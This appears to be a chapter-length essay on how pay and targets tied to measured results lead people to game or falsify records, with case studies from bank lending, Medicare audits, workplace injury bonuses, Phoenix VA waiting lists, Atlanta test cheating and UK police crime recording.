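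The plan also limits the credit examiners get for interviews with applicants, which can clear up misunderstandings about the invention. Patently-O (2025), a patent law blog, reported from conversations with examiners that they would get at most one hour of credit per case, and expected this to weaken their incentive to hold interviews. USPTO describes a looser limit of one hour for each new application or continued examination, with more if a supervisor agrees. By July 2026, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer (2026), the office was telling practitioners that it still favoured interviews and that second ones were available. Examiners may still hold fewer interviews if they have to ask permission for an extra hour of credit.

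### Loan officers paid by volume

A loan officer on a fixed salary can turn down a doubtful borrower without losing any pay. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) studies a controlled experiment in which a bank seeking new business began to pay some of its officers by the volume of loans they made. These officers made 31 per cent more loans, and the loans were 15 per cent larger, but the default rate rose by 24 per cent. If 5 out of 100 loans had gone bad before the change, about 8 out of 131 would go bad after it.

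The approved borrowers looked no riskier in the bank's records, so the difference must lie in things those records did not capture, such as a shopkeeper's evasive answer about an unpaid supplier. Economists call this soft information, as opposed to hard information such as income and credit history. Officers paid by volume gave more weight to hard information when deciding on a loan. They may have stopped asking awkward questions or ignored the answers, and the default rate alone doesn't show which.

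The bank's statistical model for predicting defaults also stopped working, probably because salaried officers had been turning away people who looked good on paper but seemed untrustworthy in person. A good credit score had predicted repayment partly because an officer had also vetted the borrower. An earlier version of the study, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), found that loans made at the end of the month were more likely to be poor ones, much as patent examiners did some of their worst work just before a deadline.

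A bank could try to prevent this by having a computer, instead of the officer, rate each borrower from hard information alone, but someone still has to enter that information. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examined almost a quarter of a million consumer loan applications under such a system. The officers had incentives based on loan volume, and manipulation was widespread.

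In a 2013 version of their research, Berg, Puri and Rocholl report that when a loan application narrowly missed the cut-off, officers entered the data again, sometimes repeatedly, until the rating passed. An officer might, for example, enter a lower figure for the applicant's living costs.

The extra attempts were concentrated where a change would get the loan approved, and they followed the cut-off when the bank moved it. Some must have been honest corrections of typing errors, but there is no reason to expect typing errors to follow that pattern. Loans with more attempts were also more likely to default, which suggests that the final figures were often less accurate than the first ones. The bank's system had kept every attempt, so the bank could have used the number of attempts as a warning sign. If the system had stored only the final version, the manipulated loans would have looked like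 any others.

### When a successor will see the file

Loan officers often have to report on borrowers they already manage. If a company gets into trouble, reporting it may reflect badly on the officer, who chose to lend or failed to notice the problem sooner. The officer can instead say nothing and hope the company recovers.

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) uses the records of a large multinational bank that had a rule moving loan officers to different borrowers after three years. Because the rule set the timing of handovers, rather than events at the borrowing company, the records show how an approaching handover changed officers' reports. The reports contained more bad news and predicted repayment better, and the bank relied on them more in deciding how much to lend.

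Officers had a good reason to report bad news before leaving, because it did less harm to their careers than if a successor exposed it. Rotation raises the chance that an officer who hides bad news will be caught, because a successor will soon review the file. The successor also has a strong reason to look carefully, since a problem found in the first month is clearly the predecessor's fault.

A loan officer who rotates out takes away knowledge that never made it into the file, such as how a company's owner behaves under pressure. The successor has to learn it again and may misjudge a sound borrower in the meantime. A three-year rule also leaves an officer plenty of time to keep quiet about a company that fails in the first year. More frequent rotation would bring bad news out sooner but lose more of the unrecorded knowledge.

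The effect of rotation also depends on who chooses the successor. In Gujarat, auditors reported false figures even though none could audit the same plant for more than three years. The plant chose both the outgoing auditor and its replacement, so neither had much reason to fear that the other would expose it. At the bank, the successor worked for the bank itself, which wanted accurate reports.

### A share of what the auditor finds

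Medicare uses private firms called recovery auditors to look for mistakes in bills it has already paid. Under the early national contracts, they generally earned 9 to 12.5 per cent of the amounts they corrected. At 10 per cent, a firm earns $1,000 for showing that Medicare should not have paid for a $10,000 hospital stay, and nothing if it reviews the stay and finds no mistake. The firms could also earn fees for finding underpayments, but most corrections were of overpayments.

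Under the contracts, an auditor had to return the fee if the hospital won on appeal, which is one of the safeguards discussed for the reader of AI answers. Hospitals still complained that auditors targeted short stays, where the doctor's decision to admit the patient was debatable and the whole payment was at stake. Auditors had less reason to pursue small billing errors, even clear ones.

Critics and defenders of the audits disagreed about how often the auditors were wrong. The health department's inspector general found that, for 2010 and 2011, hospitals and other providers appealed against about 6 per cent of the overpayment findings and won 44 per cent of those appeals. Critics could say that nearly half of the appealed findings were wrong, and defenders could say that appeals had overturned fewer than 3 per cent of all findings. The American Hospital Association's surveys of its members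 found much higher rates of both appeal and success.

None of these numbers measures the auditors' error rate. Providers tend to appeal the cases they expect to win, so the findings they contest are probably wrong more often than average. They also let some wrong findings stand because an appeal would cost more than the money at stake. To estimate the error rate, Medicare would need to recheck a random sample of all findings, including those that nobody appealed.

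Hundreds of thousands of appeals piled up before the administrative judges, and in 2014 Medicare offered hospitals 68 per cent of the disputed amounts if they dropped their appeals over short stays. It also gave the first review of short stays to organisations whose pay is not a share of the money recovered, and limited how many records an auditor could demand from hospitals with few errors. New contracts delayed the auditor's fee until the second stage of appeal and required auditors to keep their rate of overturned findings low. This last rule discourages weak findings, but it could also discourage an auditor from pursuing a correct finding against a hospital that appeals everything.

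Despite these disputes, the programme seems to have saved a lot of money. Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, estimated that each dollar Medicare spent on these audits saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing, not from money that the auditors reclaimed. Shi found no evidence that patients' health suffered, which suggests that much of this care had been unnecessary. Hospitals' administrative costs rose, mostly at the start, and included technology for judging whether a patient needed admission.

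So the fee rewarded something close to what Medicare wanted, but not the most valuable part, which was getting hospitals to stop billing for unnecessary stays. An auditor earns nothing when a hospital stops, and has fewer overpayments left to find. Shi's result is still strong evidence that paying for problems found can work, at least where the accused have the right and the money to appeal. It doesn't show that a contingency fee was better than a salary, since salaried auditors might have deterred the same waste with fewer disputes.

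### A ban on using results

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) works under the opposite rule. In the late 1990s, Congress heard complaints that managers were pressing staff to seize property and collect money to improve their statistics. Section 1204 of a 1998 reform law forbids the IRS to use records of enforcement results to evaluate employees or to set or suggest quotas. For example, a manager may not praise a tax collector for the amount collected or the number of seizures. The law also requires the IRS to judge staff partly on whether they treat taxpayers fairly, and managers must certify every quarter that they have not used enforcement results in these forbidden ways.

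This resembles the fixed fee that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for work whose most important parts are hard to measure. It also rules out the kind of bonus that raised both tax revenue and bribes in Punjab. A tax collector who decides that a family can't pay without losing its home should not have to worry about how much he collects that month.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration must review compliance every year, using samples of performance appraisals and managers' certifications. Its auditors have generally found that most managers comply, with a few violations, such as an appraisal that mentions an enforcement result, and some missing or faulty paperwork. This shows that the ban has largely kept enforcement results out of the files, but auditors who review documents can't detect a manager mentioning the monthly total in conversation.

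The reviews also can't show whether tax collectors make better decisions without targets. Seizures fell from about 10,000 in 1997 to fewer than 200 in 1999, but staff may have stopped taking property unjustly or may have become afraid to enforce the law. The ban is only one possible cause of the drop. The same law gave taxpayers new rights to challenge collection and required the IRS to dismiss employees for certain kinds of misconduct, so seizing a house would have become riskier for a collector even without the ban.

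## Bonuses for low injury counts

Many American employers pay staff bonuses for low injury counts. Of the kinds of performance pay that researchers have studied, this comes closest to paying people for having few safety incidents on record. Workers and managers can earn the bonus by preventing injuries, as employers intend, but they also help decide whether an injury is recorded, so they can also earn it by leaving injuries out of the record.

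### From a cut hand to a company's rate

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, relies on workers to tell their employers about injuries and on employers to log them. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), employers must record a work-related injury or illness if, among other things, it leads to days off, restricted duties, a transfer, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. A cut therefore goes in the log if it is stitched, but usually not if it is closed with a butterfly bandage. Each year a company executive certifies a summary of the log, according to Mondaq's *Reminder*. Most employers with at least 250 staff must send the summary to OSHA, as must those with 20 to 249 in listed industries. Jackson Lewis' *Fast-Approaching Deadline* (2026) adds that some hazardous workplaces must also send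 the detailed records.

Companies turn the log into a rate:

recordable rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The rate is the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year, so a firm with four cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 2. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues write in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (2021) that this has been the main measure of safety performance for nearly 50 years. The rate depends on the legal definition of a recordable case. In July 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the rule that made employers record work-related mental illness (*Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses*, National Law Review). A company that stops recording such cases will have a lower rate even if its employees are no safer.

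GAO estimated that 22 per cent of US manufacturers had bonuses or prizes for low injury rates in 2010, as did 45 per cent of those with 250 or more workers. Nearly three-quarters of these schemes rewarded having no reported injuries. An employer might give each worker $100 for a year without a reported injury, or pay a bonus to a whole shift only if nobody on it reports one. Some schemes reward supervisors, and some companies tie part of their executives' bonuses to the company's overall rate. To lower the recorded count, a worker can hide a sore back, a supervisor can ask a clinic to use a bandage instead of stitches, and an executive can limit how much effort the company puts into finding injuries missing from its records.

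A company also benefits from a low rate. OSHA uses injury records to choose sites for inspection, many insurers use them to set premiums, and some clients ask for the rate before they sign a contract. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 per cent of those whose clients had asked for their rates offered bonuses for low rates, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Larger firms were more likely to offer them, which may explain part of the difference.

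### How many injuries are missing

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers about the injuries in their logs. *Comparing Workers' Compensation claims with establishments' responses to the SOII* (Nestoriak and Pierce, 2009) describes the survey as the primary source of US figures on non-fatal work injuries. To see what the survey missed, *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) matched its records for Michigan with other databases, including workers' compensation claims. According to HealthDay's *U.S. Job Injury Stats Miss Most Cases* (2006), the combined databases held 79,400 cases from 1999 to 2001 in which a worker lost more than seven days of work. The BLS had 30,800, so its survey missed 61 per cent.

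Researchers can also use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many injuries appear on no list. Suppose employers' logs contain 60 injuries, compensation records contain 80, and 48 are on both lists. The compensation records include 48 of the 60 logged injuries, or 80 per cent. If they include the same share of all injuries, there were 80/0.8 = 100 in total. In that case, the logs missed 40 injuries, and 8 are on neither list.

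This estimate assumes that an injury on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But an employer who talks a worker out of reporting an injury may also talk the worker out of claiming compensation, which makes the estimated total too low. Poor matching raises the estimate, because a misspelled name can make one injury look like two.

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, applied the method to records from six states and also concluded that the survey missed a substantial number of cases. They cite a Dutch study which estimated that employers reported only 35.6 per cent of workplace injuries to the government. The size of the American undercount remains disputed. *Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses* (2008), a review in the BLS's own journal, cites published estimates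 that the survey misses 20 to 70 per cent of cases and notes that other research disagrees.

These comparisons show how many records are missing, but not why. A worker may not connect a bad wrist with the job, and an employer may misread the rules. When OSHA audited the logs of 264 worksites, almost half had errors that affected the rate it used to choose sites for inspection. The most common mistakes were fairly minor, such as the wrong number of days off.

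Doctors and nurses who treat injured workers have seen deliberate suppression more directly. In a survey for a 2009 GAO report, over a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to undertreat workers so that an injury would not have to be recorded. But employers may apply such pressure to win contracts or keep insurance costs down, even if nobody at the company gets a bonus.

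### Whether bonuses make it worse

There is much less evidence that bonuses themselves cause underreporting. For its 2012 report, GAO looked for American research published since 2001 and found six studies of safety incentive programmes. Only two examined whether workers reported their injuries, and neither found that the programmes made a difference. Only one of those two covered bonuses for low injury rates, while the other covered rewards for safe behaviour. The bonus study surveyed nurses in two states about how often people in their workplaces reported injuries. Nurses can't count injuries that colleagues have hidden from them, so the study is weak evidence that the bonuses are harmless.

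A third study, of construction, found that bonuses for low injury rates had no effect on the recorded rate. If the bonuses had led many workers to hide injuries, that rate should have fallen, unless more people were getting hurt. But GAO warned that limitations in all six studies made it unsafe to generalise from them.

GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom thought that bonuses for low rates could discourage reporting, mostly when the injury was minor or easy to hide and the reward was large. This fits the suppression model. They were more worried about team bonuses, because a worker who reports a sprained ankle then costs everyone else money. In the closest statistical evidence, from a retail chain that tested employees for drugs after accidents, researchers found signs that the tests discouraged people from reporting minor injuries that were easy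 to hide. So workers do seem to keep quiet when reporting could hurt them, but a drug test threatens their jobs, which is a bigger threat than losing a bonus that may be only $100.

The effect may also vary a lot between workplaces. Three of the four studies that looked at safety culture and reporting found that workers were more likely to report injuries where management encouraged open discussion of safety. GAO concluded that how an employer manages safety affects reporting more than any single programme does. The best test would introduce bonuses at randomly chosen sites and compare the logs with medical records, but researchers usually can't get those records.

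### What an honest low count is worth

Even if everyone reports every injury, a low count may be weak evidence of low risk. Suppose a small site averages 0.5 recordable injuries a year and injuries occur independently. The chance of a year without an injury is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. If the risk doubles, the chance is still 37 per cent.

| Injuries expected per year | Chance of one clean year | Chance of three clean years in a row |
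|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 22% |
| 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.2% |

Someone who starts out thinking that a site is equally likely to average 0.5 or 1 injuries a year should, after one clean year, put the chance of the lower rate at 61/(61 + 37), or 62 per cent, a small change from 50 per cent. Three clean years are better evidence, but even the safer site has only a 22 per cent chance of having them. The same arithmetic applies to a company that counts rare, serious incidents with an AI system.

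Now suppose the site's manager gets $1,000 for each clean year. If the manager halves the expected number of injuries from 1 a year to 0.5, the average annual bonus rises from about $370 to $610, a gain of $240. In a year with exactly one injury, hiding it is worth the full $1,000 if nobody finds out. Prevention may also require new equipment or slower work, while leaving an injury out of the log requires neither.

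Bigger companies have the same problem to a lesser degree. A firm with 500 full-time workers and a true rate of 1 can expect five recordable injuries a year. With random variation, it will have between one and ten in about 98 per cent of years, which gives a published rate between 0.2 and 2. In a 2020 report, Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of data covering more than three trillion hours of work and concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. They think using the rate to compare companies, projects or teams is nearly always statistically invalid.

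Companies can still act on the causes of injuries, but the finding means that changes in one company's rate over a year or two are mostly due to chance, so a bonus based on them mostly rewards luck. The rate is more informative for a whole industry, where the hours worked run into the hundreds of millions. Hallowell and colleagues also found no discernible link between the recordable rate and deaths, so a company with few sprains and cuts can't assume that it is also controlling the dangers most likely to kill people.

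### The explosion at Texas City

In March 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with flammable liquid while workers were restarting a unit. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness.

BP set up an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, at the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguishes personal safety, which is about slips, falls and similar accidents, from process safety, which is about preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Uchenna Izundu, in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes its finding that BP had significantly improved personal safety but "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

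The panel treated the improvement in personal safety as real, so BP's mistake did not depend on false injury records. Installing a handrail to prevent falls does not fix a faulty gauge on a tower. The managers' error resembles surrogation because they treated a measure of personal safety as if it were safety in general. Workers at the refinery may also have kept quiet about problems, since the panel found, according to GAO, that they feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. None of this shows that the bonuses caused the explosion, because managers could have neglected process safety without them.

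BP paid for the panel, which still found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries, as CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* notes. The panel was freer to be harsh than Gujarat's auditors because a federal agency had called for the inquiry, the disaster had drawn wide public attention, and the panel's members did not depend on BP to hire them again the next year. The CSB also asked BP's executives to improve incident reporting and use new safety indicators.

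### Paying for hazards found

An employer can instead reward people for reporting hazards, suggesting improvements or completing inspections. Workers who report problems then receive a bonus instead of losing one. Hazards are also much more common than injuries, so luck has less influence on the count. GAO estimated that 14 per cent of manufacturers had rewards for safety-related behaviour in 2010, and nearly 70 per cent of those rewarded suggestions for improving safety. In the construction study that found no effect from bonuses for low injury rates, rewards for behaviour were linked to lower rates.

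US regulators have consistently favoured rewards for reporting hazards but have changed their position on bonuses for low injury rates. In a June 2011 memo, OSHA (2011) set rules for incentives at sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. GAO reports that these sites could no longer reward workers for low injury rates. In 2012 OSHA criticised prize draws for uninjured workers and bonuses for injury-free teams, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

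In 2016 OSHA issued a rule that prohibits employers in general from retaliating against workers who report injuries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018) explains that the rule's preamble suggested safety incentive programmes were generally suspect. OSHA softened its position in October 2018 without changing the rule. In *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, Stille (2018) told the agency's regional offices that an employer may even withhold a bonus because of a reported injury, as long as it has taken adequate precautions to ensure workers feel free to report. A promise not to retaliate may not be enough if the bonus is large. Stille suggested adding rewards for identifying hazards, training on the right to report, and a way to measure how willing employees are to report.

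That memo was still on OSHA's website in August 2026. In a revised version of *Further Improvements to VPP*, OSHA now asks employers with sites in the voluntary programmes to take care with bonuses for low rates. The OSHA manual that took effect in June 2026 requires these sites to have a hazard reporting system with an anonymous option, investigate near misses, and make sure discipline doesn't discourage reporting. But it also requires them to keep their injury rates below their industry's average. OSHA therefore still gives companies a reason to want a low recorded rate, whether or not they pay workers bonuses for one.

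People can game the alternatives too. A worker paid for each hazard reported can report three loose cables separately and ignore a corroded valve that would take a week to investigate. If the employer pays only for serious hazards, someone has to judge which ones are serious, and that person may underrate them to protect a budget. A supervisor paid for completed inspections can fill in the checklist without leaving the office. If workers earn a reward for reporting near misses and lose a bonus for injuries, a worker who bruises an arm can collect the reward and keep the bonus by calling the accident a near miss.

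Some safety professionals want to directly measure protection against the most dangerous hazards. In ASSP's *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), Elif Erkal of the Construction Safety Research Alliance recommends high-energy control assessments, alongside other measures. An observer looks for hazards with enough energy to kill or seriously injure someone, such as a deep trench or a suspended load, and checks whether each has an effective safeguard. If 16 out of 20 do, the score is 80 per cent.

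This measure would have been closer to what mattered at Texas City than a count of falls, if the observers understood how a refinery can explode. An observer with a bonus for high scores could still visit on a quiet day or count a warning sign as a safeguard. Random visits and back-checks would make both harder. Unsafe conditions are easier to back-check than unreported injuries, because an unguarded trench is often still there the next day, while a worker who has hidden an injury has a reason to keep hiding it.

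## Official inquiries into falsified figures

Statistics can show that somebody has changed a record, but they seldom show who knew about it or what a supervisor said to a clerk. Official investigators can sometimes learn this by interviewing staff and reading their email. In 2014, inspectors from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reviewed more than a million emails in an inquiry into its hospital and clinics in Phoenix. Investigators in Atlanta had already conducted over 2,100 interviews about school test scores, and in Britain a parliamentary committee examined how police record crime. In all three cases, managers or politicians judged people by figures that those people helped to produce.

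### Waiting times in Phoenix

The VA wanted its clinics to see veterans within 14 days. It measured an existing patient's wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to come in, and a new patient's wait from the day a clerk created the appointment or put the patient on an official electronic waiting list.

Managers and doctors had money at stake. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), the Phoenix director, Sharon Helman, listed shorter waits among her achievements for 2013. Her rating brought a pay rise of about $2,500 and an award of $8,495. Primary care doctors' performance pay depended partly on how many days away their third open appointment slot was. (The first two slots may be last-minute cancellations.)

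Booking clerks could shorten a recorded wait without anyone being seen sooner. Suppose an existing patient asks on 1 March to come in at once, and the first opening is 12 April. If the clerk enters 12 April as the desired date, the computer shows no wait instead of 42 days. Inspectors asked 40 primary care clerks and supervisors how they chose the desired date, and 30 said they based it on when a slot was free. Some staff also took appointments with long waits and rebooked them for the same day and time with a later desired date.

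Clerks often printed out new patients' requests and put them in a drawer before creating appointments. If a veteran phoned on 1 March and a clerk created an appointment on 20 May for 30 May, the recorded wait was 10 days instead of 90. Holding requests back also left doctors' calendars emptier, so their third open slot came sooner. Between February and May 2013, while clerks were doing this, the average time to that slot for new patients fell from 111 days to 18.

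To estimate the real waits, inspectors took random samples of completed appointments and looked for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care.

| | Reported | Found by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of the desired date, June to August 2013 | 86% | about 59% |
| New primary care patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | about 16% |
| Veterans waiting for an appointment, April 2014 | under 300 in national data | about 1,400 on the official list and over 3,500 not on it |

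The samples left out patients who were still waiting, so they may understate the problem. But some wrong figures came from data errors rather than manipulation. The national count was too low because of a data entry problem, which technicians fixed the day after Phoenix reported it. Staff also noticed dead patients reappearing on the waiting list, and one suspected colleagues of tampering. In the seven cases inspectors could trace, an automatic routine had restored the names because nobody had entered a date of death.

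Many people knew or suspected that the waiting times were wrong. The VA's regional office reported misuse of the desired date in January 2012. In July 2013, after the director's office announced "extraordinary" progress, an analyst objected that patients were waiting at least six weeks before anyone made them an appointment. In March 2014, a doctor elsewhere in the VA asked how Phoenix had cut new patients' waits from 238 days to 7. Christopher Burke, the chief of primary care, wrote to a colleague: "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" Yet five weeks earlier, Burke had asked whether clerks had instructions to leave later slots empty. He was told they did not, and concluded that the waiting list was simply badly run.

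Two Phoenix doctors, one of them retired, were the main complainants. Complaints reached the inspector general's hotline, and a congressional committee took them up. HMP Global Learning Network reports that VA head Eric Shinseki resigned two days after the inspectors' interim report in May 2014. A whistleblower had alleged that 40 veterans died waiting for appointments, and inspectors found 40 who had died while on the official list. They also examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not establish that the delays caused any deaths.

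The VA removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts and took back the director's pay rise and award. In July 2015 a new complaint led the VA Office of Inspector General to examine how Phoenix handled referrals to specialists, and the office made 14 more recommendations. *Phoenix VA Caught In Appointment Cancelation Scheme, Again*, an article on a veterans' website, quotes the office's finding that staff had wrongly cancelled referrals during 2015. The inspectors attributed some of the cancellations to confusion about procedures, which changing performance contracts would not fix.

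### Test answers in Atlanta

Atlanta's school district judged its schools mainly by Georgia's annual multiple-choice tests. It set targets for the share of pupils who met the state's standards and the share who exceeded them. A school that met its targets got higher ones the next year, even if the new class was weaker.

*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, by Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, describes how pay, principals' jobs and public recognition depended on schools' results. If a school met 70 per cent of its targets, every employee received between $50 and $2,000. The superintendent, Beverly Hall, received tens of thousands of dollars over the years. She told principals that she would replace them if they didn't meet their targets within three years, and she replaced 90 per cent of principals during her tenure. At a compulsory annual celebration in a stadium, staff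 from successful schools sat on the floor and the rest sat in the upper stands.

Some teachers cheated during the test. One had told her pupils in advance that "check your answers" would mean somebody had a wrong answer. Others corrected the answer sheets afterwards, often at weekend gatherings, according to WSB-TV's *CRCT Report*. The broadcaster adds that some children did not get special educational help because their false scores were too high.

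The investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They identified 178 educators as involved, 82 of whom confessed. The answer sheets give some idea of the scale, although the counts of schools and educators don't show what the pupils would have scored honestly. The state flagged a class if its number of wrong answers changed to right ones was more than three standard deviations above the state average. It flagged over a fifth of classes at 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, but at only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

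The 178 included 38 principals. The investigators concluded that Hall and her senior staff "knew, or should have known", which is weaker than a finding that they ordered the cheating. They had received warnings. In 2008 Michael Milstead, a middle school principal, told a meeting that pupils were arriving with high scores despite being years behind. An area director berated him for it and later told him the district no longer needed him, and he resigned.

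The cheating came to light because Kathleen Mathers, who ran a state education office, reported the suspicious erasures to the governor, as Bowers recalls in Balch & Bingham's *Georgia Press Association* (2012). The governor first let the district investigate itself. He appointed the special investigators after officials judged the district's report incomplete, according to the Office of Governor Sonny Perdue's *Governor Names Former DeKalb DA Bob Wilson, Former Attorney General Mike Bowers* (2010).

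By the time pupils took the 2010 test, the erasure results were public and the state had sent monitors to some schools. At Parks Middle School, the share of flagged classes fell from 89.5 per cent to 4 per cent. Several principals said the publicity had made pupils afraid to erase, but offered no proof that pupils had erased less. At Cook Elementary, the share fell from 40.7 to 5 per cent after monitors arrived and a principal who had coordinated cheating left. At that principal's new school, which had no monitors, it rose from 3.9 to 19.4 per cent. The general drop came before the special investigators started work, so it is evidence that scrutiny reduced cheating, but not that later reforms lasted.

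### Crimes that police did not record

A police force with a target for reducing crime can get closer to it by not recording offences, as American police did during Nixon's crackdown. UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014) reports that a House of Commons committee found strong evidence that police in England and Wales under-recorded crime, particularly sexual crimes, including rape, in many areas.

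WiredGov's *Why we can’t rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014) reports that the committee blamed poor police leadership and "lax compliance" with a national recording standard designed around victims. The committee also found that the attitudes behind the false recording had become ingrained, according to UK Parliament's *Minister questioned on accuracy of crime statistics* (2014).

Criminologists had known about the problem for much longer. An article in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Crime Statistics* argues that it should not have surprised anyone, since at least 50 years of studies had found that what police record depends on how they see their job. Officers would still have this discretion without targets, so abolishing targets could remove one reason to misuse it but would not make the figures reliable. UK Parliament's *Crime statistics inquiry* also lists a letter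 about police whistleblowers that the committee's chair, Bernard Jenkin, sent to a minister on the day the report came out.

Jenkin proposed regular audits, an end to targets, and more emphasis on honesty and accountability. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Administration Select Committee Debate* (2014), he said that many police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee police forces, had already dropped targets because they distorted behaviour.

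A reform of this kind can make performance look worse. If a police force starts to record 900 of every 1,000 crimes reported to it, up from 800, recorded crime rises by 12.5 per cent even though there is no more crime. Similarly, the share of new patients seen within 14 days in Phoenix fell from 50 to 35 per cent, and Burke said this was because clerks had started to work through the waiting list more efficiently. A payer who keeps the old target during a reform therefore penalises people for correcting the figures.

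### How managers got false figures without ordering them

Supervisors in Phoenix gave clerks a list of appointments with waits of more than 14 days and told them to "fix" or "address" them. The supervisors told inspectors they meant correcting errors, which would have been legitimate. But 11 of the 34 staff familiar with the list said they had "fixed" appointments on it or had been instructed to, and one supervisor admitted telling clerks to change the desired date.

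An email from October 2012 comes closer to a written order. A senior doctor told a colleague that staff must never use the "next available" booking function, because it was a "killer" for the performance score. The doctor said to give each patient a time frame instead, such as two months, and to treat the resulting date as the desired date. Even this could pass for scheduling advice, and Helman herself had told supervisors earlier that year to speak up if she ever asked them to break a rule.

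In Atlanta, Hall asked principals one by one, in front of their colleagues, whether they would meet their targets, and nobody dared to say no. The district's chief lawyer told investigators that one of her main duties was to give Hall "deniability". An inquiry that looks only for an explicit order to cheat could clear the managers who did most to make cheating likely.

Atlanta school officials also punished people who reported cheating. Jackie Boyce, a test monitor, said he saw teachers pointing out answers in 2009 and wrote this on the official form. An area director gave him blank forms and told him to leave out the allegation, because the public could ask to see the forms. Boyce later reported that pupils at another school said their teacher had given them answers. The director accused him of coercing the children and reprimanded him.

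Jimmye Hawkins, an interim principal, was demoted less than three weeks after giving evidence about another area director's conduct. That director said she had begun the demotion months earlier and didn't know Hawkins had been interviewed. The district reinstated Hawkins only after the story reached the local media.

The evidence of retaliation in Phoenix is weaker. Twenty-six current and former staff complained of problems such as bullying, reprisals and fear of losing their jobs, but most of the allegations were second-hand and inspectors could not substantiate them.

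Punishment can also change who stays in the job. If a district replaces principals who miss an unrealistic target, those who meet it by cheating are more likely to remain. Cheating could then become more common even if no individual principal became less honest.

### Checks that depended on the people under scrutiny

VA rules required hospital directors to certify every year that they followed the scheduling policy. In May 2013, headquarters waived the requirement after directors resisted because they worried that the inspector general might later find the certified results inaccurate. Their worry may have been reasonable, since a director can't watch every clerk, but it also suggests they had little confidence in their figures.

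Directors filled in a checklist instead. Phoenix reported that it identified and avoided improper scheduling, and so did 114 of the 127 other facilities that responded. A year later, the VA's own audit found that some staff at 76 per cent of facilities said they had been instructed to enter a date other than the one the patient wanted.

Outside checks did not always help either. The inspector general had published 20 reports on waits and access to care since 2005. In 2008 the VA's health service rejected all nine recommendations in a report on alleged manipulation in another region. When the regional office sent a team to Phoenix in 2013, the assistant head of the department that managed scheduling supervised the visit closely, which limited what the team could review.

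In Atlanta, the office that investigated complaints was part of the district, so it wasn't independent. Boyce's forms went to an official responsible for the schools he was monitoring. Mathers worked for the state, and her evidence came from the company that scanned the answer sheets. She could see that something was wrong and tell the governor without the district's cooperation or permission.

### Bonuses, fear and impossible targets

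The Atlanta investigators thought the bonuses gave staff "little incentive to cheat", and mostly blamed pressure to meet targets and fear of dismissal or public ridicule. At one school, the principal made a teacher crawl under a table during a staff meeting because of low test scores. The size of the bonuses supports this account, even though people who confess have a reason to blame fear rather than greed. If a teacher on $50,000 a year thinks that low scores carry a 10 per cent chance of losing a year's pay, the expected loss is $5,000, more than twice the largest bonus.

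Cheating also made the targets harder to reach. Suppose 60 per cent of a school's pupils can meet the standard, and each year's target is three percentage points above the last reported result. In the first year, the staff need to add three false points to reach 63 per cent. If the pupils' real performance never changes, the staff need to add 15 points in the fifth year, and a new principal who reports the true result will seem to have caused a collapse.

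In Phoenix, the inspectors blamed a shortage of staff and appointments, rising demand, an outdated scheduling system, and ethical lapses among managers. The VA's national audit concluded that the 14-day target was "simply not attainable" without more appointments. Pay also mattered, because shorter recorded waits helped the director and some doctors earn more. But the clerks who changed the dates described pressure from their superiors. Cancelling their managers' bonuses would therefore have helped only if that pressure had eased too, and it would not have created more appointments.

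### What an inquiry into a scandal can't measure

Official inquiries usually start after someone has raised an alarm, so their findings can't show how common gaming is. The VA's inspectors, for example, opened investigations at 93 sites because of allegations. They would have had less reason to investigate a hospital that had the same bonuses but kept honest records.

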